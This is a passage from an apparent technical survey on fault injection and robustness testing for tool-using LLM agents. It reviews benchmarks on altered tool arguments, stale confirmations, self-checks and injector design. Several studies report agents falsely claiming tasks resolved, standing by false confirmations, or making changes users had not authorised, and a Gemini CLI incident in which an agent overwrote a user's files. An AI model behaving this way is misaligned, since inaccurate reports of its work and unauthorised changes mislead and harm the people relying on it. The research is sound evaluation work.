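Zhu and colleagues gave two language models this safety check and asked them to finish tasks after ambiguous faults. In 58 matched cases, models that also received a planner's suggestion for the next action reached a provably safe completion 30 times. Models that received only the evidence and a prompt to use it did so 9 times. The planner itself may not be the reason for the improvement, because in tests without a language model, three simpler decision rules completed as many cases as the planner, 28 of 37. The experiment also supplied a full list of possible delays and outcomes, which an agent connected to an outside bank would not have.

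### Altered arguments

An altered call, unlike a lost one, gives the agent a real answer to the wrong request. The closest test is in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026), the current version of the study behind AgentProp-Bench. The study intercepted the first tool call after the model had written it and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The tool then worked normally on the altered call.

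Gurram paired each of these runs with a clean run of the same task by the same model. A program compared the calls, their arguments and the final answer with the correct ones.

| Runs compared | Wrong without the alteration | Wrong with the alteration | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,085 pairs | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 points |
| 376 pairs in which every call in the altered run executed without a validation error | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 points |

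The overall difference understates the harm of an altered call, because in many runs no altered call reached a tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool at all in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and its error rate hardly changed because it was already wrong about 95 percent of the time. The second row avoids this problem but selects runs by what happened after the alteration, so Gurram presents it as a description rather than a causal estimate.

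In the largest group, 157 of the 286 pairs in which a right result became wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument. In 152 of these, the model's own arguments had been correct, so the alteration alone explains the wrong call. The agent could have noticed that the result was about Manchester or the wrong date, but agents rarely recovered this way.

These results come from older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, in a harness that did not tell them the exact format of each tool's arguments. They don't show how often a current model would notice. Gurram also withdrew an earlier estimate that errors propagate with a probability of about 0.62, after finding that the old scoring method did not measure propagation.

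The measured harm depended heavily on the scoring method, even for the same runs. A panel of three language models put the harm at only 2.5 points. The panel compared answers with a task description that didn't contain the correct values, so it often couldn't tell a correct temperature from one for the wrong city.

Unlike an altered query, which only misinforms the agent, an altered payment changes the account. If the bank has paid 12 euros instead of 1,200, sending the 1,200-euro payment again could bring the total to 1,212 euros, or to 24 if the conversion error recurs. Reusing the same idempotency key might not help either, because the service may just return the result of the 12-euro payment.

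The agent therefore has to compare what the service executed with what it meant to request, including the recipient and the amount. A format check would accept both 12 and 1,200 euros. Gurram suggests comparing the executed arguments with the user's request, which would catch a wrong city or patient. The harness can make this comparison only if the call is altered before it leaves the harness, or if the service returns the arguments it received. Otherwise the agent has to look up the payment in the bank's records and check that it exists and that the amount is correct.

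## What happens when the world does not respond as expected?

An agent can make the right call to a service, get a true response and still be wrong about the state of the world. The service may accept the call but then fail to carry it out, or carry out only part of it. The change may also disappear later, or someone else may change the same records. Agents almost always check their work, but the checks miss many errors and often come too early. When conditions change during a task, even strong models tend to continue with the old plan.

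### When a true response goes out of date

Suppose the bank books the payment for invoice 4417 at 10:00 and confirms it. At 10:20 the bank reverses the payment because an automatic check has flagged the supplier's account. The confirmation was true when the agent read it, but the invoice is now open again, and the agent won't find out unless it rechecks.

| What happens | What a check right after the payment shows | What the agent needs to do |
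|---|---|---|
| The bank accepts the payment and never books it | invoice open | check the effect as well as the response |
| The bank books the payment but doesn't send the supplier the payment notice | invoice paid | check every part of the intended result |
| The bank books the payment and reverses it 20 minutes later | invoice paid | check again later |
| A colleague pays the invoice just before the agent's payment arrives | invoice paid | look for a second payment and ask for a refund |

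Programmers call the conditions that should hold after an action its postconditions. Here, the supplier should have received 1,200 euros exactly once, the invoice should be marked as paid, and nothing else should have changed. Agents can meet the first two conditions but fail the third. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that reached the user's goal, the model also made a change the user had not authorised.

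### A folder that may never have existed

In July 2025, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to move his files into a new folder. He reported that almost all of them were lost. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one file.

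If the command reached the operating system as written and created nothing, this was a dynamics fault. The moves that followed were not faults, because the system handled them as it normally does. When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can rename the file to the folder's name, and the next file moved then replaces it. The agent issued these commands because it wrongly believed the folder existed. Listing the folder's contents before the first move would have revealed the problem.

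It is unclear whether the fault was silent. Slashdot quotes Gemini's explanation that the command "likely failed silently", but a model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. If an error message appeared, the fault was loud and the agent misread it. Gupta's original post is no longer online, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers are still wary of AI coding assistants*.

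### Can agents trust their own checks?

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents check their work. Luo and colleagues ran ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. For each run, language-model judges located the first moment at which the agent had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official test to see whether the solution was correct when the agent began to check it.

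| Measure, averaged over ten models | Result |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check found an error | 61.4% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90.3% |
| Solutions that passed the check and were correct | 51.5% |
| Wrong solutions that the agent repaired after finding an error | 49.4% |

A passed check is right only about half the time, even though 90 percent of correct solutions pass, because many first solutions were wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 solutions are correct. About 27 of those pass. The check also passes 38.6 percent of the 70 wrong solutions, which adds another 27.

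A failed check is much better evidence than a passed one, because the solution was wrong in 92.7 percent of the cases where a check failed. Agents should therefore take a failed check seriously and look for further evidence after a passed one. Their checks were still useful overall, as average accuracy rose by 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

Luo and colleagues did not inject faults, so the errors in this study were mostly the agents' own. All ten models used the same harness, which may have encouraged them to check. The results show that a check can miss an existing error, but they don't cover cases where the world changes just after a correct check.

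### Checking again later

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents must repair faults in business software while simulated users keep using it. For a separate stress test, they altered one task so that an outside process put the database fault back about once a second. The agent could not reach this process, so no repair could last. They ran one agent configuration 17 times on each version of the task, altered and normal.

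On the normal task, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported the repair every time. On the altered task, it reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. In each of those runs, its test write had succeeded in the short interval before the fault returned. The agent had read a true result, but a second test a few seconds later would have failed.

Fu and colleagues present this as evidence about their grading software, which rejected all 11 false reports, rather than about agents. One configuration on one altered task can't show how common the mistake is.

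The main experiment was broader, with 3,000 runs of ten model and harness combinations on 20 tasks. After the agent stopped, the software had to work normally for three minutes under continued traffic. The repair also had to survive a restart or a return of the conditions that triggered the fault.

In 782 failed runs, the repair was in place when the agent declared the task complete, but it did not last. In 756, the agent declared completion while the service was still outside its normal limits. Some runs are in both groups. These counts are approximate, because the failure analysis covers 1,948 failed runs while the main results imply 1,861.

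Making the right repair was often not enough. Agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but only 59 percent of these passed. In 340 of the runs that failed, the only problem was that the service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining. More often, the original fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent hadn't cleaned up. In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, for example by setting a limit on database connections correctly and then raising it too far.

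Waiting longer was not associated with better results. Fu and colleagues could compare quick and slow finishers on twelve tasks. On eleven of these, agents that stopped within two minutes of their last correct action passed more often than those that took at least five minutes. The slower agents may have spoiled a working repair by making further changes, or they may have continued because they could see that the service still had problems. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Fu and colleagues recommend testing the service under traffic and leaving a working repair alone.

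### Rebuilding the picture and replanning

If a later check shows that something has changed, the agent has to find out what is true now and whether its plan can still work. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 227 tasks in simulated environments. Each environment contains a trigger that changes the state or removes a tool under conditions that may depend on the time or location. In one example, the agent has to buy the cheapest flight, but prices change before it finishes and a different flight becomes the cheapest. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent should then tell the user.

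To make sure the changes mattered, Hui and colleagues had one agent write a plan for each task as if nothing would change, and another carry it out in the changing environment. They kept a task only if the change made the plan fail.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39 percent of the tasks. Even when Hui and colleagues gave models eight attempts per task and counted any success, the best result was below 50 percent. When they removed the triggers and retested four models, all four did better and their ranking changed, so results in a stable environment did not reliably predict which model would adapt best. The tests date from May 2026 and don't cover more recent models.

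Difficulty depended on the kind of change. Models coped fairly well with an expired time window or a wrong location, but poorly when one failure caused others or a handover between places went wrong. Comparing successful and failed runs, Hui and colleagues found three recurring mistakes:

- Agents kept following the old plan, for example by repeatedly trying a route that had become blocked.
- They noticed a problem but misjudged its cause, for example by treating a new legal restriction, which no retry can clear, as a technical error.
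- They adapted the plan but didn't check the result. One agent reassigned resources successfully without noticing that they still didn't meet the full demand.

An agent's conversation history may make it harder for the agent to drop the old plan. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) used STT-Arena tasks in which the user's request changed partway through. In 120 GPT-5 runs, keeping the environment and the full conversation gave a pass rate of 11 percent, the same as starting over. Keeping the environment but replacing the conversation with what had been done and what remained raised the rate to 52 percent.

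This suggests that agents benefit from an up-to-date description of the state. But the evidence is indirect, because the request changed rather than the world. If the world has changed, the agent must first query it again to learn which completed steps are still valid.

### Effects that remain after a plan fails

A new plan doesn't undo the old plan's effects. Trofimov and Novikov describe this problem using an effect history, which builds on their distinction between what happened and what the software around the agent has observed.

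The events include attempts to carry out an operation, the effects of those attempts, and compensating actions, such as refunds, meant to cancel an effect. The observations record whether the software classifies an attempt as confirmed, failed or unknown. A task made up of several calls, called a workflow, ends when the software commits it as complete or aborts it. An effect survives if it happened and nothing has neutralised it. A workflow is safe if the surviving effects match how it ended.

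Trofimov and Novikov identify eight anomalies.

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An agent pays an invoice, gets no confirmation and pays again |
| Missing effect | The software marks an order as complete although the payment never happened |
| Orphaned compensation | The software issues a refund without knowing whether the original payment happened |
| Uncompensated residue | A cancelled trip leaves a non-refundable ticket |
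| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, which the company then refuses |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a meeting room that another branch of the task had reserved and then cancelled |
| Conflicting effects | Two workers publish incompatible changes to the same file |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier has already acted on an offer when the company withdraws it |

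Some of these can arise without any channel fault. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim the list is provably complete, and they leave out planning errors and problems with what an agent reads.

Their example of a trip shows how correct calls can add up to a bad result. An agent has a budget of 1,500 euros for a flight and a hotel:

1. To save time, it books both at once. The flight costs 900 euros and the hotel 700, and both bookings succeed.
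2. The total is 1,600 euros, so the workflow breaks the budget and aborts.
3. The agent cancels the hotel, which neutralises that booking.
4. It tries to cancel the flight, but the ticket is non-refundable. The flight booking survives, and 900 euros are lost.

Both services worked normally, and every response was true. The agent needed to know the total before it paid. A price quote would have provided the total, and a temporary hold on both bookings would also have protected the agent from a price change before purchase. Without either, the agent could have booked the flight first and then looked for a hotel that cost at most 600 euros. This would have taken longer, but it would have let the agent change its plan.

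Even if the agent stays within the budget, the hotel's booking system can fail after the agent has bought the flight, leaving an incomplete trip and a ticket that can't be refunded. Trofimov and Novikov argue that software outside the services can't guarantee that either both purchases happen or neither does, unless the services support a preparation step before the final commitment. They derive this limit from their definitions and relate it to a classical database problem, but leave a formal proof to future work.

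Compensation also has limits. The agent has to know that an effect happened before it tries to cancel it, or a refund may create a new error. Once a supplier has bought materials in response to an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse the purchase.

### Two workers and one file

In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, two coding workers start from the same version of a shared file, B. Worker 1 publishes update U1 and worker 2 publishes update U2, each without seeing the other's change.

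Suppose that publishing replaces the whole file. Whichever of U1 and U2 arrives second overwrites the other. Both workers receive a true confirmation, but one of their updates is gone. This looks like a dynamics fault to the worker whose update disappeared, because the state changed though it took no further action. Someone who could see both workers would find that the file system had worked as designed.

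The updates conflict because they don't commute, so their order changes the result. Two additions to an unordered list would commute, and both would survive. For updates that don't commute, Trofimov and Novikov propose a mediator that controls the order of access. If the file keeps earlier versions, one update can also be rolled back and reapplied on top of the other. If the effects are irreversible and there is no mediator, no general method can repair the conflict.

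Reading the file again just before publishing reduces the risk, but the other worker can still publish in the short gap between the two steps. A conditional write closes this gap, as it does for duplicate payments. The service accepts U2 only if the current version is still B. If it isn't, worker 2 has to read the new version and revise its update.

### What tools declare about their effects

An agent can use a hold, a refund or a conditional write only if the service offers one and the agent knows about it. The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach four hints to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with an open outside world. No hint covers how to undo an action, look up its outcome or prevent a conflict with another action.

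Trofimov and Novikov examined how developers use these hints in 98,291 tools from the protocol's official registry as of 27 July 2026. One publisher supplied 45 percent of the tools and set all four hints on every one, so they also calculated the figures without that publisher.

| Share of tools | All publishers | Without the largest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
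| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| Destructive hint set on a tool that can change something | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Marked as destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Developers set the destructive hint on 65.8 percent of all tools, but mostly on tools that only read data, where it has no meaning.

The census leaves out servers without a remote address, and only 4,838 of the 9,234 remote servers contacted returned a list of tools. Trofimov and Novikov also didn't call any of the tools, so the census shows what is declared about them but not how they behave. A service may therefore support refunds or safe retries without declaring it. Its developers can explain these features in the tool's description or include them in its parameters, but an agent then has to learn the rules separately for each tool.

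## How can an experiment keep the channels apart?

To keep the channels apart, an experimenter changes the loop at only one point and records what happens on both sides of it. The records must show what the model wrote, what the service executed, what changed in the world and what the agent read. Without them, the experimenter can easily conclude that an agent is robust when the fault never occurred, or that a model recovers well when the harness retried automatically.

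### Three places for an injector

The pseudocode below handles one tool call. It has three hooks, points where an injector can step in.

```
def handle_call(issued):
    sent = action_hook(issued)        # list of calls that go out
    response = NO_ANSWER
    for call in sent:
        response = service.execute(call, dynamics_hook)
    shown = observation_hook(response)
    ledger.record(issued, sent, response, shown, service.state())
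    return shown
```

In a clean run, the action hook returns a list with only the issued call, and the other two hooks change nothing. The action hook drops a payment by returning an empty list, and the harness reports the missing answer as a timeout. The action hook delivers a payment twice by returning the call twice. The dynamics hook can stop the bank from booking a payment it has accepted. The observation hook receives only the finished response.

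| Hook | Where it sits | What it must leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Action | after the harness saves the model's call, before the call goes out | the saved call, the service's normal behaviour and its real response |
| Dynamics | inside the service or its database | the call as it arrived and the response on its way back |
| Observation | after the service produces its real response | the executed call and the state |

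If the action hook altered the call before the harness saved it, the conversation the model reads would list a payment of 12 euros as the model's own request.

Many published injectors use a single wrapper around the tool call. Which channel a fault belongs to depends on whether the wrapper runs the tool before returning the fault. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) places such a wrapper between agents and MCP servers. The wrapper produces wrong values by altering the server's real output, so these are observation faults. It produces error messages and calls that hang forever without contacting the server, so these are action faults.

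The mix of faults is based on problem reports from 1,774 public code repositories, and its weights imply that about 79 percent of the faults never reach the server. If the call is a payment, a fault that never reaches the server means that no money has moved, so retrying is always safe. To test the dangerous case, where a retry would pay twice, the injector has to let the payment go through and then replace the confirmation with an error.

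### Checking the injector

The effect ledger has to be independent of the software under test. Xu's test service recorded every effect in a separate database. After lost responses, the versions without keys repeated all 16 additions to a list of alerts and all 17 ticket updates. A repeated update can leave the ticket with the same final value, so comparing final states could miss it. Another 17 writes took effect only once because they were conditional.

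The experimenter can also use the ledger to check that corrupting a reading did not change the state, by comparing the state just before and just after the observation hook runs. This comparison must come before the agent's next call, because an agent that reads a wrong balance may then change the account itself.

A clean run shows what the agent does without a fault, but the injector's software may disturb the agent even when it injects nothing. Iannillo and colleagues therefore ran each task without their wrapper and again with a wrapper that passed everything through unchanged. They found no significant difference in 18 comparisons. One clean run per task is still too few, because in Kraishan's study only 63.3 percent of pairs of clean runs ended in the same state.

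Replaying a recorded run removes some of this variation. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records every tool response in a clean run, then runs the agent again with the same responses except for one. Calls that aren't in the recording go to the real tool. A developer can modify the agent and test it against the same fault. Adding retries to the weakest of five agents raised its success rate after some timeouts and errors from as low as 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but its success rate with outdated data stayed at 3 or 4 in 10.

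Replay is best suited to observation faults. Replaying a recorded payment confirmation doesn't make the payment again, so the experimenter has to set the account to match the recording before any later call goes to the real bank.

LIMBO's paired worlds do the reverse, keeping the text the agent reads the same while changing the hidden outcome. They can expose an agent that succeeds by luck, for example because it always retries after a timeout and the request happened to be lost.

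### Faults that never fire

A fault injected into a tool has no effect if the agent never calls that tool. *ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) gave three OpenAI models five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and made a tool hang. The agents answered correctly in 15 of 45 runs, and in all 15 they never called the hanging tool. The model o3 was right in 9 of its 15 runs, compared with 3 of 15 for each of the other two models, because it did more of the work without tools, not because it recovered better from the fault.

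If a fault fires in only some runs, averaging over all runs understates its effect. A fault that lowers success by 40 points when it fires, but fires in only half the runs, will appear to lower it by 20. In the MCP study by Iannillo and colleagues, no fault fired in 55 of 450 runs. Excluding these runs raised the measured drop in task completion from 60 to 67 percent. In 17 of the 55, the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for its use of tools.

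Leaving out runs in which the fault never fires can also distort the result, because the agent's behaviour affects whether it fires. The remaining runs may involve harder tasks or agents that depend more on tools. It is best to report results with and without the excluded runs, and to inject the fault into a call that the agent also made in its clean run.

If each call has the same chance of failing, an agent that makes more calls encounters more faults. In the MCP study, one agent framework averaged 8.6 faults per run and another averaged 1.8. A difference in their scores could reflect how many faults each one encountered as well as how well it recovered.

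The injector should therefore log each fault when it fires. Xu's first experiment did not directly record whether a response had been lost or delayed, so Xu classified 500 trials on each operating system as unknown. A later experiment added these records and confirmed the fault in all 500 trials on Linux.

### Retries inside the injector

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on customer-service tasks and general research questions. They measured fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1, and the paper concludes that models handle technical failures gracefully.

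The published pseudocode suggests another explanation. For each call, the injector works as follows:

1. With probability 0.2, it selects a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
2. It then makes up to three recovery attempts, which succeed with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If one succeeds, it runs the real tool and returns the normal result.
3. If all three fail, it returns the fault to the agent.

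The accompanying text describes these attempts as retries by the agent, but in the pseudocode they take place inside the wrapper, without the model. The probability that a call shows the agent a fault is therefore

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

So the agent sees a fault in about 2 percent of calls, although the stated fault rate is 20 percent. In a task with five calls, the chance of seeing at least one fault is about 10 percent, but it would be 67 percent if every selected fault reached the agent. Even an agent that failed every time it saw an error would keep about 90 percent of its normal accuracy on these tasks.

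If the experiments used this code as printed, the high scores are weak evidence that the models can recover from faults, because the test rarely required them to.

The pseudocode also determines the channel, because the wrapper returns a fault without running the tool. Every visible fault therefore comes from a dropped call, including the type described as truncated response data. In this test, an agent can repeat a refund after a timeout without risk of paying it twice, so the results can't show whether its retries are safe.

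To test the model, the experimenter should turn off automatic retries or place the injector between the retry software and the model. To test a complete product, the experimenter should leave retries on and place the injector between the harness and the service. The log then has to distinguish the harness's attempts from the model's, so that the experimenter doesn't attribute the harness's recoveries or duplicates to the model.

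### Did the agent see evidence against the false information?

Even when a fault fires as planned, an experimenter can draw the wrong conclusion about detection. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to change a flight. The injector suppresses the change, but the tool reports success, so the agent faces both a dynamics fault and a false observation. In one run, the agent tells the customer the flight has been changed, and only afterwards reads the reservation, which still shows the old flight. In another, the agent reads the unchanged reservation first, then makes the same false claim. The fault and the claim are the same in both runs, but in the first the agent had not yet seen the evidence against its claim.

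SSCBench contains 120 cases from simulated airline and retail customer service. Three of its four faults alter a value that the agent reads: a return date, a payment type or the option chosen for an ordered product. The fourth is the suppressed flight change.

For each case, He and colleagues define what counts as evidence against the false information. The evidence must come from a source that is at least as authoritative, concern the same item and request, and be independent of the injected change. It must also be enough to contradict the false information, given what the agent can know. They include a case only if they can show a sequence of ordinary tool calls that would reveal such evidence before the agent first uses the false information.

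Each of five models faced faults only on tasks it had already solved without one. The fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. The table covers the suppressed flight change, with one run per task and model. The run totals are calculated from the percentages given for each model.

| When evidence against the false confirmation appeared | Runs | Agent relied on the confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent first used the information | 57 | 17 |
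| Afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, or 72 percent. In just 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had already seen contradictory evidence. In the other 84, it failed to check in time, which calls for a different improvement.

Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both relied on the false confirmation every time, but DeepSeek-V4 Pro never obtained the evidence in its 30 runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra obtained it too late in 20 of 25. The timing also varied when the same model repeated the same case, in 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs.

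The altered return dates are better evidence of poor detection. They put the return flight before the outbound flight, and both dates appeared in the same response, yet agents accepted the wrong date in all 149 runs. Agents also accepted the wrong payment type in 89 of 150 runs, although they already had evidence that it was wrong.

Small changes to the interface can look like changes in an agent's ability to detect errors. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to 0, and the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115.

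The table doesn't prove that early evidence prevents mistakes, because the agents decided whether to look. A cautious agent may be more likely both to check and to doubt what it reads. Still, any claim about detection should state how many agents had seen contradictory evidence. The same applies to the 58.8 percent of wrong values that agents questioned in Kraishan's study, since a plausible wrong number may not conflict with anything the agent has read.

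### Scoring each stage

An agent can handle one stage of a fault well and the next one badly, so each stage needs its own score.

| Stage | What the experimenter compares |
|---|---|
| Noticing | the agent's words and actions with the evidence it had seen by then |
| Replanning | its next actions with those that were safe and could still complete the task |
| Final state | the service's records with the intended result, including any unwanted changes |
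| Duplicates | the number of effects in the ledger with the number intended |
| Truthful report | the agent's final message with the ledger |

Task success alone can hide an action fault that the agent handled badly. Suppose the network delivers the payment for invoice 4417 twice. The bank confirms it once, and the success test asks only whether the invoice is marked as paid. An agent that never checks for duplicates passes. The same test also passes every agent in the following invented example, where the bank has made the payment but its response is lost:

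| What the agent does after the timeout | Success test | Payments in the ledger | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the payment and reports it | passed | 1 | true |
| Assumes the payment went through and reports it as confirmed | passed | 1 | true only by luck |
| Pays again and reports one payment | passed | 2 | false |
| Pays again, gets one payment refunded and doesn't mention it | passed | 2, one refunded | incomplete |

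Checking the account balance would catch the third agent but not the fourth. To catch the second, the experimenter has to run the paired world in which the request never arrived. In that world, the second agent's assumption leaves the invoice unpaid.

A combined score can also hide success. One of Xu's measures required both that an action take effect exactly once and that the program mark it as complete. In 25 trials, the full version of the program carried out the action exactly once but failed the measure because it didn't mark the action as complete. The simplest version passed in the same trials.

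An agent's final message can also be misleading about how it handled a fault. In SSCBench, 17 agents relied on the false confirmation despite having seen evidence against it, and 14 of them still stood by it at the end. Another 27 saw the evidence only after relying on the confirmation, and 26 of them no longer stood by it at the end. Judged by the final message alone, the second group looks better, although both groups relied on the false confirmation. He et al. therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising a false belief and repairing its effects.

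Code can count payments, but a person or an automated judge has to interpret an agent's words to decide whether it noticed a problem. He et al. compared automated judges with human reviewers. AgentRx, a tool for diagnosing failed runs, found 82 percent of the runs in which an agent had relied on false information, but identified the exact step in only 51 percent. It found only 9 percent of the cases in which no contradictory evidence had appeared. It also reported reliance on false information in 16 of 30 faulted runs that had none. Mazumder and Lia use fixed rules to decide whether an agent passes, and a language-model judge only to describe how it responded.

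## Which channel does the most damage?

Studies that compare the channels disagree about which one does the most damage. In a simulated balancing task, false readings and outside forces did more harm overall than altered actions. In the largest comparison for tool-using agents, disturbed readings barely lowered accuracy, but that study uses different fault labels, and its observation faults left the meaning of the text intact. How long a fault lasts and whether the agent can discover it in time often seem to matter more than which channel it enters through.

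### Balancing a pole

The question is older than tool-using language models. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) studied the cart-pole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart back and forth to keep a pole upright on it. They trained four agents without disturbances and then disturbed one channel at a time: they added errors to the readings of position, angle and speed (observation), added a force to the agent's push on the cart (action), or tapped the top of the pole (dynamics).

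Two of the agents used standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. The other two had trained against adversaries, one with Pinto and colleagues' method and one with a variant that uses several adversaries. Each disturbance followed one of five patterns over time, and its strength rose from a level most agents could handle to one that none could. The score was an average over 25 episodes of up to 250 steps.

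| Pattern | Readings | Push on the cart | Tap on the pole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise at every step | little harm | little harm | steady decline as the noise grows |
| Sudden, lasting change | sharp fall once the agent loses control | PPO almost unaffected up to 5 newtons, then a sharp fall | large decline |
| Impulse of two steps | no significant effect, even at very high values | sharp fall | sharp fall |
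| Repeating wave | score soon drops to zero | PPO holds up best | poor scores for all four agents |

Glossop and colleagues conclude that agents withstand action disturbances better than disturbances to observations or dynamics. The table supports this for repeating waves, but for short impulses, observation disturbances did the least harm.

A likely reason is that a false reading doesn't itself move the pole. Once a brief error ends, the agent sees the true position again and can correct its last few pushes. A brief unwanted push or tap does move the pole, perhaps too far for the agent to recover. If the disturbance continues, false readings do more damage, because the agent needs accurate readings to see the effect of unwanted pushes and compensate for them.

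The ranking also depends on how strong the experimenters made each fault. They measured errors in the readings in metres and radians but disturbances to the push in newtons, and a tenth of a radian can't be compared directly with 5 newtons. The agents trained against adversaries did no better overall than the standard ones.

### More robots, but no ranking

The experiments in Robust Gymnasium (Gu et al., 2025) cover many more tasks, but they don't rank the channels either. In one, a simulated two-legged robot learned to run while random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 disturbed its readings or its actions. Rewards fell as the noise increased, and they fell most when the robot had trained without noise. Again, noise of 0.1 may not be equally severe in a reading and in an action.

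To test environment faults, Gu and colleagues switched to other robots and algorithms. A four-legged robot, for example, had to cope with changing wind and with gravity that varied between normal strength and twice that. It scored much lower than it did in a stable environment, but we can't tell how the same robot and algorithm would have coped with comparably severe false readings.

Their comparisons within a single channel are more informative. When noise hit the four-legged robot's actions every 50 steps, the loss grew as the noise rose from 0.01 to 0.1. Noise in its readings did more harm when it came every 50 steps than every 100. False readings chosen by a language model did more harm than random noise within the same limits. The size, frequency and content of a fault therefore all affect the damage within a single channel, and a fair comparison between channels would have to match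 all three.

### A ranking for tool-using agents

Zhou and colleagues attempted such a comparison for language models in AgentRobustBench. They took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. In each task, the model must call the right tool with the right arguments, and code rather than a language model checks the call. They then used 22 types of perturbation, most of them based on problems developers had reported on GitHub, to make 3,522 disturbed versions of the tasks. They tested 21 models.

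The table shows how far each model's accuracy fell below its score on the undisturbed tasks. The averages are calculated from each model's published results.

| Benchmark's label | What changes | Average drop | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | typos in the request; paraphrases of the request or the tool descriptions | 2.7 points | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| Action | extra tools that resemble the right one | 15.0 points | −1.0 to 20.0 |
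| Transition | an error message in place of the first tool result | 29.3 points | 17.4 to 57.7 |
| Reward | misleading names, prices or response times for tools | 40.8 points | 31.8 to 50.9 |

The ranking, with observation faults as the least harmful, is less clear than it looks. Almost all the action and reward tests leave out the 51 tasks from one of the five sources, while the undisturbed score includes them, so the drops are calculated from partly different sets of tasks. The largest MUA-RL model, a Qwen model trained for tool use, even seemed to do slightly better with the extra tools. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the extra tools helped the largest models identify the right one, but the different mix of tasks could also explain this.

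### What the labels cover

The observation faults in this benchmark could do little harm. Zhou and colleagues had a language model write the typos and paraphrases, with instructions not to change the meaning, numbers or names. A second model then compared 196 pairs of original and disturbed texts and found none in which the intent had shifted. The agent could still read everything it needed, as the invoice agent could if it saw "Balence: 5,000 euros". A reading of 500 euros would be a different kind of fault because the number itself would be wrong.

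Even so, typos lowered accuracy by almost 8 points on average and by up to 13 in one model. The three kinds of paraphrase had little effect, so the average across all four is only 2.7. Despite the instructions, one typo changed a doctor's name to "Dr. Smmith", which the second model flagged because the agent might copy it into the call. Such an error is closer to a real observation fault because it changes information the agent uses.

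The other labels don't match the three channels either.

- The "action" tests change the list of tools before the model chooses one. The harness sends whatever call the model writes, so nothing drops or alters it on the way.
- The "reward" tests change the names and descriptions in the same list. In some, the user asks for a cheap option and a wrong tool has "Budget" in its name, although its description gives a higher price. Models often went by the name.
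- The "transition" tests are dropped calls, and so action faults, as noted earlier.

In the paper's formal model, the observation includes the tool list with its names and descriptions. By that definition, the "action" and "reward" tests also disturb what the agent observes, and observation faults would account for both the smallest and the largest drops in the table. Developers who relied on the original labels might decide not to worry about observations, but if they used the definition they would check tool descriptions first.

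None of the 22 types returns a plausible wrong value, alters an argument after the model writes it, or makes a service accept a call without carrying it out. Zhou and colleagues list some of these gaps, including invented results, outdated data and tools that report success but change nothing.

The ranking therefore can't be compared with results from studies of corrupted tool outputs. Yang and colleagues altered search results and found the wrong content in 68 percent of final answers. That figure is the share of answers that contain an error, whereas the 2.7-point drop is the difference in accuracy with and without typos or paraphrases. AgentRobustBench also scores only the tool call, so it doesn't test whether a model repeats a wrong tool result in its answer to the user.

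### Differences within each category

The average for a category also hides large differences within it. In all six transition tests, the model sees an explicit error after its first call, but the drop depends heavily on the error message. The averages for all 21 models are again calculated from the published results.

| Error message | Average drop | Drop for o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Response is not valid JSON | 14 points | 4.0 points |
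| Timeout | 15 points | 8.5 points |
| Server error | 23 points | 9.5 points |
| Response doesn't match the expected format | 30 points | 18.6 points |
| Too many requests | 43 points | 63.8 points |
| Invalid or expired credentials | 49 points | 61.3 points |

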